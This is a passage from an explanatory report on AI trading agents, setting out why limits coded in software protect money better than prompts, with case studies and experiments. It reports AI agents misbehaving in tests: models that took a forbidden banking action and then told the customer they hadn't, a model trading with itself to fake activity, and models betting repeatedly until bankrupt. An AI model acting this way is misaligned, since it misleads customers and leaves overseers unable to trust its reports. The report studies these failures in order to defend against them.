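| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$1,094 | 8.4 | 8.8 | $1,876 | $1,067 |

All seven models did better in Monk mode, and the average loss fell from 41% of the account to 7%. This effect is much larger than that of a sentence about rational investors, and it supports the case for prompting. However, Lu and Wang are high-school students, and their figures run about a week past the official end of the season. Each model had only one account in each mode, and all of them traded the same few shares in the same weeks. A mode that discourages trading will also look good whenever trading loses money.

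The prompt may not account for all of the improvement either. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contests, describes Monk mode as having strict, compulsory stop-losses, which are orders to sell once the price falls to a set level. If software enforced them, Monk mode combined a prompt with a guardrail outside the model.

Only Grok and Qwen reduced their leverage by much in Monk mode. The other five models still averaged between 8.5 and 9.4 times. At 8.8 times leverage, a price move of about 11% in the wrong direction wipes out the money behind a position. Monk mode reduced most models' losses over those few weeks but did little to protect them from a sudden large loss. DeepSeek also paid 47% more in fees than in Baseline, despite being encouraged to trade less.

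Other contests have had similar results. The median model made a profit in only two of 11 public contests in which AI models traded or made other market decisions, according to a comparison cited by ThinkAdvisor. Season 2 of Alpha Arena, which should run longer and include more controlled comparisons, had not begun by late November 2026, according to Sina.

### Prompting a model out of its caution

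The people who deploy an agent may not want it to be cautious. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes how Jake Nesler, a software engineer, spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude his approach to trading, then gave it a simulated account of $100,000. The agent kept choosing large, stable companies, but Nesler repeatedly overrode it and pushed it towards riskier trades. It made about 7% in 30 days, compared with about 4.5% for the S&P 500, but at times it was down by as much as 22%. One month is too short to tell whether the extra return came from skill or extra risk.

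Nesler used the same method as the Monk mode, but in the opposite direction. Caution that comes from a model's training or prompt is a default that later instructions can change. A firm can place its instructions where customers can't edit them, and developers train models to give such instructions priority. This makes them harder to override, but customers' messages still enter the same model and affect what it does. A trader who wants to take more risk has an incentive to keep trying to override them.

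Nesler also let the agent bet about $30 on a prediction market. It won around 60% of its bets on the price of bitcoin but eventually lost all the money. In the first season of Alpha Arena, all six models won between 25% and 30% of their trades, and two still made a profit. An instruction that makes a model right more often therefore doesn't protect it from losing money if its average loss is much larger than its average gain.

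### When a shift in the odds is enough

A prompt can't rule out any output, but a good enough one might make a disastrous output too unlikely to matter. Models can be very consistent. GPT-4, for example, gave the same pair of answers in all 100 runs. But a rare answer can easily fail to appear in 100 runs. A clean record also applies only to situations like those tested, and Lobstar Wilde made its mistake after a crash had erased part of its memory.

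Limits in software can also fail, because a programmer may enter the wrong figure or overlook a way for money to leave an account. But other people can read the code to check for these mistakes, and a correctly written limit also applies to requests nobody anticipated. Nobody can check a prompt the same way, because its effect depends on how a particular model responds to it.

For many small, reversible decisions, a prompt that only makes errors less likely can be enough. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 expense claims, and each error costs $20 to correct. A prompt that cuts the error rate from 5% to 4% lowers the expected cost from $10,000 to $8,000. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of that cost is only about $400, so the saving is dependable. A hard limit would add little here, since no single error does much harm.

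The errors may not be independent, though, because every claim goes through the same prompt. One misleading instruction can cause the same mistake thousands of times, as the reversed price lists could have done in Alpha Arena. Even for small decisions, someone has to check a sample of the results while the mistakes are still easy to correct.

Prompts offer too little protection against rare, large and irreversible losses. The agent in the earlier example had a 63% chance of making a fatal error within a thousand actions. A prompt that made the error ten times rarer would reduce this to about 10%. That is a large improvement, but 10% is still far too high for somebody's life savings, and after 10,000 actions the chance would be back at 63%.

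Leverage can turn a reversible decision into an irreversible one. An investor who owns shares outright can wait for the price to recover after a 5% fall, but an investor with 20 times leverage loses their entire stake.

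## Limits on stakes, losses and repeat bets

An investor can stake too much without borrowing anything. The earlier bet had a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Someone who stakes everything on it ten times in a row keeps any money only if all ten bets win, which has a 0.6% chance of happening. Ten wins would multiply the original sum by 1,024, so expected wealth still grows to 6.2 times that sum. This is more than any more careful plan would give, even though the investor will almost certainly end up with nothing.

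### How much to stake on a good bet

Suppose the investor instead stakes the same fraction of current wealth, f, in every round. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series about 60% of the rounds are wins, so in a typical round wealth changes by a factor of

(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

A larger stake makes the first part bigger and the second part smaller. To find the best balance, take the logarithm and set its slope to zero. This gives 0.6 / (1 + f) = 0.4 / (1 − f), so f is 0.2, and staking 20% of current wealth each time produces the fastest long-run growth. Gamblers and investors call this the Kelly stake, after John Kelly, who published the idea in 1956. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give the general formula for a bet that wins with probability p and pays a profit of r dollars for each dollar staked:

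Kelly stake = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

A negative result means the bet loses money on average, so the right stake is zero. The table shows what $100 becomes after 100 rounds of the 60% bet.

| Stake in each round | Expected wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% | $5,050 | $749 |
| 40% | about $220,000 | $78 |
| 60% | about $8.4 million | 2 cents |
| 100% | about $8.3 billion | $0 |

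At a stake of 40%, expected wealth grows by 8% a round, while the median, the middle outcome, shrinks by about 0.2%. The average rises despite the falling median because a few investors with unusually many wins become very rich.

Each extra dollar staked on this bet adds 20 cents of expected value, however much the investor has already staked. A fully risk-neutral model will therefore stake as much as the software allows, rather than stopping at 20% or 40%. The newest models are close to risk-neutral in small lotteries, though several become more cautious with larger sums. A firm that sets a 50% cap as an emergency limit, expecting the model to stay well below it, may find that a risk-neutral model stakes 50% every time.

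The Kelly stake is also correct only if the investor knows the odds. If a model estimates a 60% chance of winning and the true chance is 55%, the correct stake is 10%, and staking 20% removes all the growth. Staking half the calculated amount would still produce growth of about 0.5% a round. If the 60% estimate is right, half the stake keeps about three quarters of the growth. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports that most implementations stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount because the formula is so sensitive to errors in the estimate. A smaller stake also reduces the risk of a large loss. With many small bets at correctly estimated odds, an investor who uses the full Kelly stake has about a one in two chance of losing half the starting money at some point, compared with about one in eight with half the stake.

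Recent models can state the formula but don't reliably use it. Grady and colleagues gave five models a simulated bankroll of £100,000 and the real odds for the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. Each model played the season five times and had to build its own forecasts. All five lost money on average, and six of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never went bankrupt. Both sized their bets by systematic rules, and in one run GPT-5.4 cut its stakes to pennies after concluding that it couldn't beat the bookmakers.

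In seven of the 25 runs, the model wrote code to calculate the Kelly stake but never called it when placing a bet. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function that would have staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, but its run ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a match between Burnley and Luton. A check in the betting tool would have blocked that bet whether or not the model called its own function. Better stakes couldn't have made these models profitable, however, because their forecasts were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds and the right stake for most of the bets was zero.

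### Models that keep betting

A cap on each bet limits losses much less when a model can bet again. The best evidence comes from *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), which was revised and extended for the NeurIPS 2026 conference. Six models played a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%. Each dollar staked returned 90 cents on average, and the Kelly formula gives a stake of minus 5% of the bankroll, so the best choice was not to bet.

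Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. It played 1,600 games in which the software fixed every bet at $10, and 1,600 in which the model chose bets between $5 and $100. The researchers also varied the prompt in 32 ways. With fixed bets, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games. When they chose their own bets, the rate rose for every model, to 5.4% for Gemma-2-9B, 6.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, about 21% for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for Llama-3.1-8B.

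In that comparison, the models that chose their bets could also bet ten times as much, so Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum. One group had to stake exactly $10, $30, $50 or $70 in every round, and the other could stake any amount up to the same figure. Averaged over three models, free choice still led to more bankruptcies at every cap, by 7 to 45 percentage points, even though the average bet was smaller. The risk also depended heavily on the prompt. These runs used one that combined five additions, including an instruction to set a target and a hint about hidden patterns. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule.

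A further test on Llama-3.1-8B added one freedom at a time.

| Who chooses the stake | Went bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Average stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, always $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 | $67.80 |
| Model, once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 | $36.60 |
| Model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 | $30.90 |
| Model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 | $31.10 |

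Letting the model choose its stake only once made little difference, and so did raising the cap from $70 to $100. Being able to choose a new stake after each loss had a large effect. The model then always bet again after its first loss and kept going for about 16 rounds.

Capping each bet did not close the gap because the cap doesn't limit the total staked, and the model loses 10% of that total on average. The model staked a total of about $70 per game when it chose once, for an expected loss of $7, and about $490 when it chose every round, for an expected loss of $49, nearly half its money. Total stakes may not explain the whole effect. In the tests with equal caps, free choice still led to somewhat more bankruptcies when the researchers compared games with the same total staked, though each difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

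Letting the models set their own limits worked badly. In a second game with several losing investments, prompts that told the models to set their own goals nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. The models often raised the target during play, so it no longer worked as a stopping point. Stating plainly in the prompt that the slot machine loses money and that stopping at once is best worked better. With a cap of $70 and free choice, this cut Gemini's bankruptcies from 32% to 2% and Llama's from 82% to 47%. Llama still went bankrupt in almost half of its games after being given the right answer, which is a strong reason to put the stopping rule in software.

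All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and two of them are small. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) also let GPT-4.1 choose its bets on simulated slot machines, but that model is no newer. When the prompt states the odds, the strongest 2026 models would probably calculate the expected value and refuse to play. Real markets have no stated odds, and in the football test a model could keep betting for months with forecasts worse than the bookmakers'. The closest evidence on newer models is therefore the six ruined bankrolls in that test, though they don't show whether losses made the models bet again.

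### Caps on orders and on total exposure

The simplest limit is a cap on order size. Software multiplies the quantity in each order by the current price and refuses the order if its value exceeds a set amount. This works well against a single absurdly large order, such as the transfer that emptied the Lobstar Wilde wallet. It works less well if the cap is too high, if it applies only to parts of an order and not to the whole, or if the price is missing. All three problems occurred at Citigroup on 2 May 2022.

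The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank over the incident and published a detailed timeline in its *Final Notice* (2024). A trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created $444 billion of orders across 349 stocks. The trader checked one figure on the screen, which should have shown the true value. But a price feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

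Citigroup's order system had hard limits and soft warnings. The hard limits, $2 billion and 200 million shares for any one stock, stopped orders worth $248 billion. The average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion, so most were under the limit. The soft warnings appeared in a single pop-up with 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed them all without scrolling, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation showing that the remaining basket was worth about $196 billion.

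Other controls suspended many of the remaining orders, and a trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day. By the time the trader cancelled the basket 14 minutes later, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, fined it another £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

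Only the hard limits, not the soft warnings, stopped any of the mistaken basket, and they blocked more than half of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. The trader was human, but an AI agent that is free to dismiss a warning is in much the same position, since the warning is only more text in its input.

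The system also displayed a warning about the basket's total value, but only to report that the value "cannot be found" because market data was missing. A well-designed cap blocks any order whose value can't be calculated. The level of the cap matters too. Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup introduced a $4 billion limit on baskets, which would have blocked the $444 billion order but would not stop a $58 million order entered by mistake at 50 times its intended size, or $2.9 billion. A bank's trading desk must be able to place very large orders, but an agent that pays invoices or rebalances one family's savings can have a cap just above its normal orders.

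An order-size cap cannot stop a flood of small orders, but an exposure cap can, because it adds up everything the agent holds and refuses any order that would take the total above the limit. The failure at Knight Capital, a US broker, on 1 August 2012 shows why an exposure cap is necessary. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) found that a technician had copied new software to only seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, orders of a new type activated old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disconnected the part that counted how many shares the code had already bought or sold, so the code kept sending orders.

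In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares, and the firm lost over $460 million. The average trade was about 100 shares, so no sensible cap on single orders would have caught the problem. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were building up, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the old code, but nobody acted on them.

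Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working, which caused those servers to run the old code as well. An automatic limit can block further orders while people are still looking for the cause. The total it checks must also include orders that are still waiting to trade, which Knight's position limits ignored. Otherwise, an agent that sends ten orders at once could pass ten separate checks, each against a balance that doesn't yet reflect the other nine.

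The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required such limits for US brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), these brokers must have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate", both for each customer and for the broker itself. According to an SEC summary, they must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders of an unreasonable price or size, whether singly or over a short period. The Knight incident is the standard example of what the rule was meant to prevent, and it happened while the rule was in force, so the existence of a rule is little evidence that a limit works.

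Brokers still make some of the same mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists failings such as unreasonable thresholds and temporary increases that brokers never reversed. Citigroup had a limit that suspended sales of a stock after a large price move. In March 2020 it raised this limit from 5% to 15% because of the pandemic, and it did not review the change until after the mistaken basket two years later. FINRA recommends that brokers test whether hard blocks trigger, and that staff record their reasons for releasing an order that triggered a soft block.

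An agent that trades US shares is normally subject to its broker's limits, but these mainly protect the broker and the market. A customer whose agent loses $20,000 in ten orders of $2,000 has probably not come near any of them. Agents need limits of their own, and many published designs have none. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. Code was available for seven, and none of the seven enforced a position limit or a stop-loss outside the model.

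A dollar cap is also the same for a calm asset as for a volatile one. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers several hundred agents that customers had set up on the researchers' own platform between June and August 2026, most of them trading simulated money at live prices. The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the asset's price had recently moved. The median leverage was 5 times in every group, although prices in the most volatile group moved nearly six times as much as in the calmest. Forced closures ended 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile. Both rates would probably have been higher on the real exchange, which closes losing positions earlier than the platform's simulator did.

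These forced closures accounted for 3.2% of positions but 74% of gross losses. Asking the agents to calculate how far the price could move before a forced closure did not help. Agents that stated this distance chose the same position sizes as those that didn't, and they had more forced closures (5.8% against 1.2%), perhaps because they stated it mostly when planning an aggressive trade. The customer's risk setting did change leverage. Barton and colleagues conclude that the trading tool itself should reduce leverage when prices become more volatile. They have not shown that this works, but the rule is simple to code. If prices move twice as much, the tool halves the largest position it will accept.

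### Loss limits and forced selling

Caps on exposure limit how much an agent can lose at one time. They don't prevent a long series of moderate losses, because the agent can close one bad position and open another. To enforce a loss limit with shutdown, software compares the account's current value, including losses on open positions, with an earlier value. If the account has fallen by more than a set percentage, the software cancels pending orders and refuses new ones until a person restarts the agent. A daily limit also needs an overall limit, because an agent that loses 5% every day will lose more than half its money in 14 days without exceeding a 5% daily limit.

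The shutdown rule also has to specify what happens to open positions. They can keep losing money if the agent holds them, but the software may get a poor price if it sells them. If bad news arrives overnight and the next available price is 12% lower, a stop-loss set at 5% sells at the 12% loss. With 20 times leverage, a 12% fall loses more than twice the money the investor put up, so a stop-loss cannot replace a cap on leverage.

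Automatic exits did better than the agents' own decisions on Barton and colleagues' platform. The researchers compared each position's actual result with its result under fixed orders to sell after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The fixed orders improved the result by 0.39 percentage points per position, and about 60% of this improvement came from preventing forced closures. They didn't make the agents profitable, and every order in the simulation went through at the current price, which makes any stop-loss look more effective than it would be in real trading.

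Such a control can be missing without anyone noticing. On the same platform, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders in one 48-hour period. The agent had opened each position first and then tried to add the protection. Barton and colleagues recommend a single instruction that does both or neither.

Automatic selling can harm everyone when many accounts do it together. Suppose an investor puts up $10,000, borrows $40,000 and buys $50,000 of shares, under a rule that limits leverage to 5 times. If the price falls by 10%, the shares are worth $45,000 and the investor's own money is down to $5,000. Leverage is now 9 times, and the software must sell $20,000 of shares to return to 5. If many accounts sell in this way and push the price down another 2%, the investor loses a further $500 and the software must sell $2,000 more. *CrashGym* (2026), a simulated market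 for testing agents, includes this spiral of forced sales and falling prices.

One small account won't move a large company's share price, but thousands of agents following the same rule might, and a single agent might move the price of a thinly traded coin. In a simulation by Wang and Saxena, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the models removed the effect. A loss limit's effect on a falling market probably depends on what it does when it triggers. A limit that only blocks new orders adds no selling. For an account without borrowed money, it is usually safer to block new orders and ask a person what to do with existing positions. If the account uses borrowed money, there may not be time to ask, which is another reason to keep its leverage low from the start.

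### Pauses after a loss

Under a cooling-off rule, the software blocks new positions for a set time after a loss of a certain size or several losses in a row, but still lets the agent close existing ones. The rule targets the decision that did the most damage in the slot-machine experiment. Lee and colleagues tested a locked stake rather than a pause, so their result supports the rule only indirectly.

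A pause gives a person's anger or excitement time to fade. A language model that reads the same account history an hour later will give much the same distribution of answers, because only the time in its input has changed. The pause still limits how many bets the agent can make in a day, and it gives a person time to review what happened. A firm that wants this review should require someone to restart the agent, because a timer can run out before anyone has looked. The firm could also copy the experiment more directly by fixing the size of every position at the start of the day.

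Some evidence from real use links frequent trading to large losses. On Barton and colleagues' platform, customers chose a trading style and a frequency from 1 to 5. Agents that followed price trends at the highest frequency held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the forced closures. Agents with the same style at lower frequencies had 411 positions and no forced closures. Customers who choose the highest frequency may also take more risk in other ways, so slowing their agents down might not have prevented all of those losses.

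A pause after every loss would be too strict for many strategies, since two models in the first Alpha Arena contest made a profit while losing money on most of their trades. The trigger should also count losses on open positions, or an agent could avoid the pause by holding a losing position. The pause has to apply to all the agent's accounts and markets together, because an agent that can't buy one coin may buy another.

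### Separate accounts and who bears the loss

A separately funded account is the last barrier, because it works even if every other limit is wrong. The customer moves a fixed sum into an account for the agent and gives the agent no access to any other money. If the agent can't borrow or bet on falling prices, it can lose the whole balance but no more. The protection weakens if the customer keeps topping up the account after losses, or if the balance grows in other ways, as it did in the Lobstar Wilde wallet.

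Retail customers can now buy some of these protections along with the agent. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood alone had more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026. Finder's comparison covers six products from five companies.

| Product | Protections | Terms on losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Separately funded account, alert after each trade, customer can disconnect at any time | Customer assumes all risk; Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents |
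| Public Agents | Customer approves each agent before it starts | Customer alone judges whether a strategy is suitable |
| SoFi (Composer) | Customer sets trading rules in advance and can test them on past data | Departures from the strategy are at the customer's own risk |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate sub-account, caps on capital and trade size, limits on which assets the agent can trade | Customer takes full responsibility |
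| Coinbase Advisor | Customer approves every action | Customer takes full responsibility, although Coinbase is a registered adviser |
| Webull MCP Server | No separate account described | Customer must check orders and monitor positions |

Coinbase for Agents comes closest to a full set of limits on stakes. Robinhood's separate account limits the total loss, but its alerts arrive after the trade. SoFi customers could write a loss limit into their rules. Finder's comparison mentions no automatic shutdown after losses and no cooling-off period at any of the five companies, so customers who want either would probably have to build it themselves or find another tool that has it.

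The terms also affect who has a reason to set tight limits. A broker that bears none of the loss from a bad trade, and may earn something from every trade, has little financial incentive to slow an agent down. Knight and Citigroup lost their own money, and their controls still had gaps that regulators later considered basic. Retail customers have less expertise than these firms and usually no risk department. The most useful protection for them is a low cap that is on when the account opens, because it also covers people who never look at the settings.

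## Rules that check or correct the model's output

A low cap on trade size limits how much a customer can lose on one trade, but it won't stop an agent from building an unsuitable portfolio out of small trades or approving a loan to someone on a sanctions list. Code can also enforce rules about fees, diversification and missing documents, if the model's output is in a format the code can read.

### From proposal to decision

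The model writes its proposal in a fixed format, usually JSON, which stores data as labelled fields. It returns a list of fund codes with a weight for each, rather than a paragraph recommending mostly shares and some bonds. A program reads the list and has the model regenerate it if a field is missing or a weight isn't a number. The program then calculates the portfolio's fees, volatility and concentration and compares them with the client's limits. The system accepts the proposal if it breaks none of the limits, and otherwise rejects or repairs it.

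The program has to calculate these figures from the firm's own data, because a model can be wrong about its own proposal. If the model adds a field giving total fees as 0.1%, the program should ignore it.

Repairing an output makes sense when a nearby answer would serve almost the same purpose. If a portfolio has 42% in a fund with a 40% cap, trimming the holding to 40% hardly changes the portfolio. But a payment that breaks a rule should normally fail altogether. If software had trimmed Lobstar Wilde's transfer to $1,000, a stranger would still have received $1,000.

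Rejecting orders can also reduce how much a model trades. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 quote buying and selling prices in a simulated market. The model traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, which can create a false impression of activity. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. Coded checks necessarily reduced it to zero, because they refuse any order that would trade against the same account. But the checks also cut the amount the model both bought and sold by about 15%. Of the 89 orders they refused, only 16 were attempts to trade with itself, while 63 broke a separate rule on how many prices the model could quote at once. A firm that logs the reason for each refusal can find out which rule is reducing trading and decide whether it needs that rule.

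Correcting orders before sending them can prevent some rejections. In the simulations in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a risk check trimmed an agent's positions to fit its limits. An average of 22 orders failed with the check on and 62 with it off. But returns were higher with it off, and the strictest limits gave the lowest return and the smallest fall from a peak.

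### Filters that classify text

Many products sold as guardrails are models that read a piece of text and label it safe or unsafe. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 such filters on examples that included requests and conversations about fraud, insider trading and money laundering. They scored each filter from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts the filter catches with the share of the texts it flags that are unsafe. On the finance examples, three filters scored 0, and the best scored 90.4 but still missed 14% of the unsafe texts.

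A good filter can block a request for help with laundering money, but it can't replace a numeric check. The sentence "put 70% in the technology fund" is harmless as text, and the same instruction may suit one client but breach another's limits.

What an agent tells the customer can also contradict what it did. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open models in 3,120 conversations at a simulated retail bank. In 26% of the cases where a model broke a rule, it took an action and then told the customer it hadn't. Anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. A check on the tool call before the bank's software carries it out doesn't depend on what the model tells the customer.

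The most common violation in Huyut's test was cancelling a loan outside the permitted route, which is usually open for only 14 days after signing. The models handled only about two thirds of these cases correctly. Having a second copy of the model review each action made no difference, perhaps because the second copy made the same mistake with the dates. Huyut didn't test a coded check, which could subtract one date from the other in a single line.

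### Repairing a portfolio by projection

Projection replaces a portfolio that breaks the limits with the nearest one that satisfies them. *BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) tested it on portfolios built from 16 exchange-traded funds for three types of client, each with five limits.

| Limit | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual volatility | 6% | 10% | 14% |
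| Average annual fee | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| Concentration (sum of squared weights) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Largest single fund | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Largest sector | 30% | 40% | 50% |

Each request combined a client's limits with one of eight prompts that pushed the model towards a known bias, such as "Strongly prefer VGT" (a technology fund). Three models answered 21 test requests in three ways: directly, by criticising and revising their own draft, and by writing five drafts, from which the software kept the one closest to compliance. The table shows the share of portfolios that broke at least one limit before any repair.

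| Model | Direct answer | After self-criticism | Best of five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% | 61.9% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 81.0% | 81.0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.2% | 57.1% | 52.4% |

Every portfolio for a conservative client broke a limit, whichever model and method produced it. One likely reason is the concentration limit of 0.12 for these clients. Meeting it takes at least nine funds, because even an equal split among eight has a concentration of 8 × 0.125², or 0.125. One of the published drafts for a conservative client had five funds and another had one.

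To repair a portfolio, the software takes the model's draft weights, d, and finds the new weights, w, that

minimise (w₁ − d₁)² + (w₂ − d₂)² + … + (w₁₆ − d₁₆)²

while satisfying all the limits and adding up to 1. Kukreja and colleagues also added a small penalty for volatility, so their result can differ slightly from the exact nearest portfolio.

A case with three funds and one limit is small enough to work by hand. The draft is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), and no fund may exceed 0.40. The first weight must fall by 0.30, and that money has to go to the other two funds. An equal split gives the smallest sum of squared changes, so the repaired portfolio is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). Its distance from the draft is

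√(0.30² + 0.15² + 0.15²) = √0.135 ≈ 0.37

An adviser might prefer (0.40, 0.40, 0.20), which keeps the draft's two-to-one ratio between the second and third funds. This portfolio also satisfies the cap and is only slightly further from the draft, at 0.374. Distance is a convenient mathematical measure of how small a change is, but choosing the nearest portfolio can lose proportions that the client cares about.

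After projection, none of the 189 portfolios broke a limit. The median distance between the original and repaired portfolios was 0.066, about the same as moving just under 5% of the money from one fund to another. This median understates the size of the repairs because it includes the third of portfolios that already met the limits. For conservative clients, the distances were roughly 0.22 to 0.46. The repairs mostly preserved the broad mix of sectors, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.92 between sector weights before and after, according to workshop slides by Kukreja and colleagues.

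### What the solver guarantees

All 21 requests succeeded for each model and method, but on that evidence alone, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15%. The mathematics is a much better reason to trust the repair. All five limits are convex, so any blend of two compliant portfolios is also compliant. A solver, the program that does the minimisation, can therefore search for the nearest compliant portfolio without getting stuck at a worse one. For any draft, tested or not, it either finds a portfolio that satisfies every limit or reports failure.

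The guarantee holds only if the limits are compatible and the programmer has coded them correctly. Three funds capped at 30% each, for example, can never add up to 100%. Solvers also round their numbers, so a result can be slightly over a limit. Kukreja and colleagues allowed for this by aiming a little inside each limit. A sensible system also repeats the original check on the repaired portfolio and rejects the portfolio if it fails.

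Even a perfect guarantee covers only the limits that someone has written down. One model, nudged towards a default option, put 100% of a conservative client's money in AGG, a fund that holds thousands of US bonds. Under the concentration limit, that fund counts as a single holding. Only three of the 16 available funds hold bonds, and the limit allows at most about 56% in those three combined. Correcting the portfolio therefore means moving at least about 44% of a cautious client's money into shares and gold. A client who needs the money next year might well have been better off with the model's original allocation.

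Projection also keeps as much of the model's bias as the limits allow, because it changes the draft as little as possible. In another test, a model followed the prompt about technology and put 45% of an aggressive client's money in VGT, the most the single-fund limit allows. The experiment didn't model returns, trading costs or taxes, so it can't show whether repaired portfolios would have made clients richer. A portfolio that follows the client's stated appetite for risk but ignores their age could pass all of these checks.

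### Hard gates in a simulated bank

A hard gate decides a case from its data without asking the model. At Santander's AI lab, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, compared a written policy with coded enforcement on synthetic banking cases, such as credit approvals and fraud alerts. Under the written policy, Llama 3.1 70B read the rules in its prompt and chose to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline. The coded version added gates, including these:

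| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sanctions flag and risk score above 0.9 | Decline |
| Amount above $1 million and risk score above 0.7 | Escalate |
| Information less than 15% complete | Defer |
| Money-laundering flag and risk score above 0.7 | Decline |
| Insider flag | Escalate |

The software checks the gates in order and applies the first that matches, so the order can change the outcome. For example, a transaction of $900,000 with a money-laundering flag and a risk score of 0.75 is declined, but one of $2 million with the same flag and score matches the gate for large amounts first and goes to a person. The bank may want this, but the programmer has to choose the order with such cases in mind.

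In 300 cases under normal conditions, accuracy was 42% with the written policy and 91% with coded enforcement. The share of deferrals that gave a reviewer no useful information fell from 27% to 7%. There are several reasons to discount these results.

The correct answers came from a set of rules that used the same variables as the gates and one of the same cut-offs, a risk score of 0.85. Code will naturally match an answer key written as code more often than a model interpreting a policy will. In a real bank, the right decision depends on whether the borrower repays or whether the payment is fraudulent.

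The gates also decided only 33% of the cases, while accuracy rose by 49 percentage points. If the accuracy figure covers all 300 cases, the gates can account for at most 33 of those points. The rest would have to come from other parts of the system, which generated three candidate answers for each case and sent poor explanations back to the model for rewriting. However, about 60% of the cases were deliberately ambiguous. If the accuracy figure covers only the clear cases, the gates could explain more of the rise, but the 91% would apply only to those easier cases. The researchers switched off other parts of the system one at a time but never the gates as a whole, so the experiment can't isolate the gates' effect.

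The result on deferrals is weaker still, because the researchers scored the model's deferrals with a checklist of words and details but automatically gave full marks to every deferral written by a gate. The model's own deferrals didn't improve. About 41% of them were empty under coded enforcement, compared with 27% under the written policy. Even the overall fall in empty deferrals, from 27% to 7%, could be due to chance, because the model deferred few cases under the written policy. A gate's standard explanation gives exact figures, such as information that is 11.2% complete when the minimum is 15%, but the reviewer would still have to find out which documents are missing.

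In another set of 300 cases, the researchers made the files less complete and deleted one or two warning flags at random. Accuracy dropped to 33% with the written policy and 39% with coded enforcement, a difference well within the margin of error. The rate of empty deferrals was 45% with the written policy and 9% with coded enforcement. That difference is unlikely to be chance, though the automatic full marks again helped the gates. The accuracy figures are a little harsh because the correct answers were still based on the complete files, so a sensible decision to wait for more information could count as an error. But the gates also have a real weakness, since one that depends on a money-laundering flag can't trigger if the flag is missing. A bank that measured only the quality of the explanations would have thought coded enforcement was working very well, even though it got most decisions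 wrong.

Gates do have one advantage that doesn't depend on the scoring, which is that wording affects fewer decisions. Reordering the same facts and softening the language changed the decision in 33% of cases under the written policy and 26% under coded enforcement. The changes came from the cases left to the model, because a gate uses only the numbers and flags.

### Checks between agents

Some systems divide the work among several agents. One might research a company, a second decide how much to buy, and a third place the order. A check on the final order can miss an earlier error. If the research agent invents an earnings figure, the second agent may use it to propose a purchase that satisfies every limit on size and concentration.

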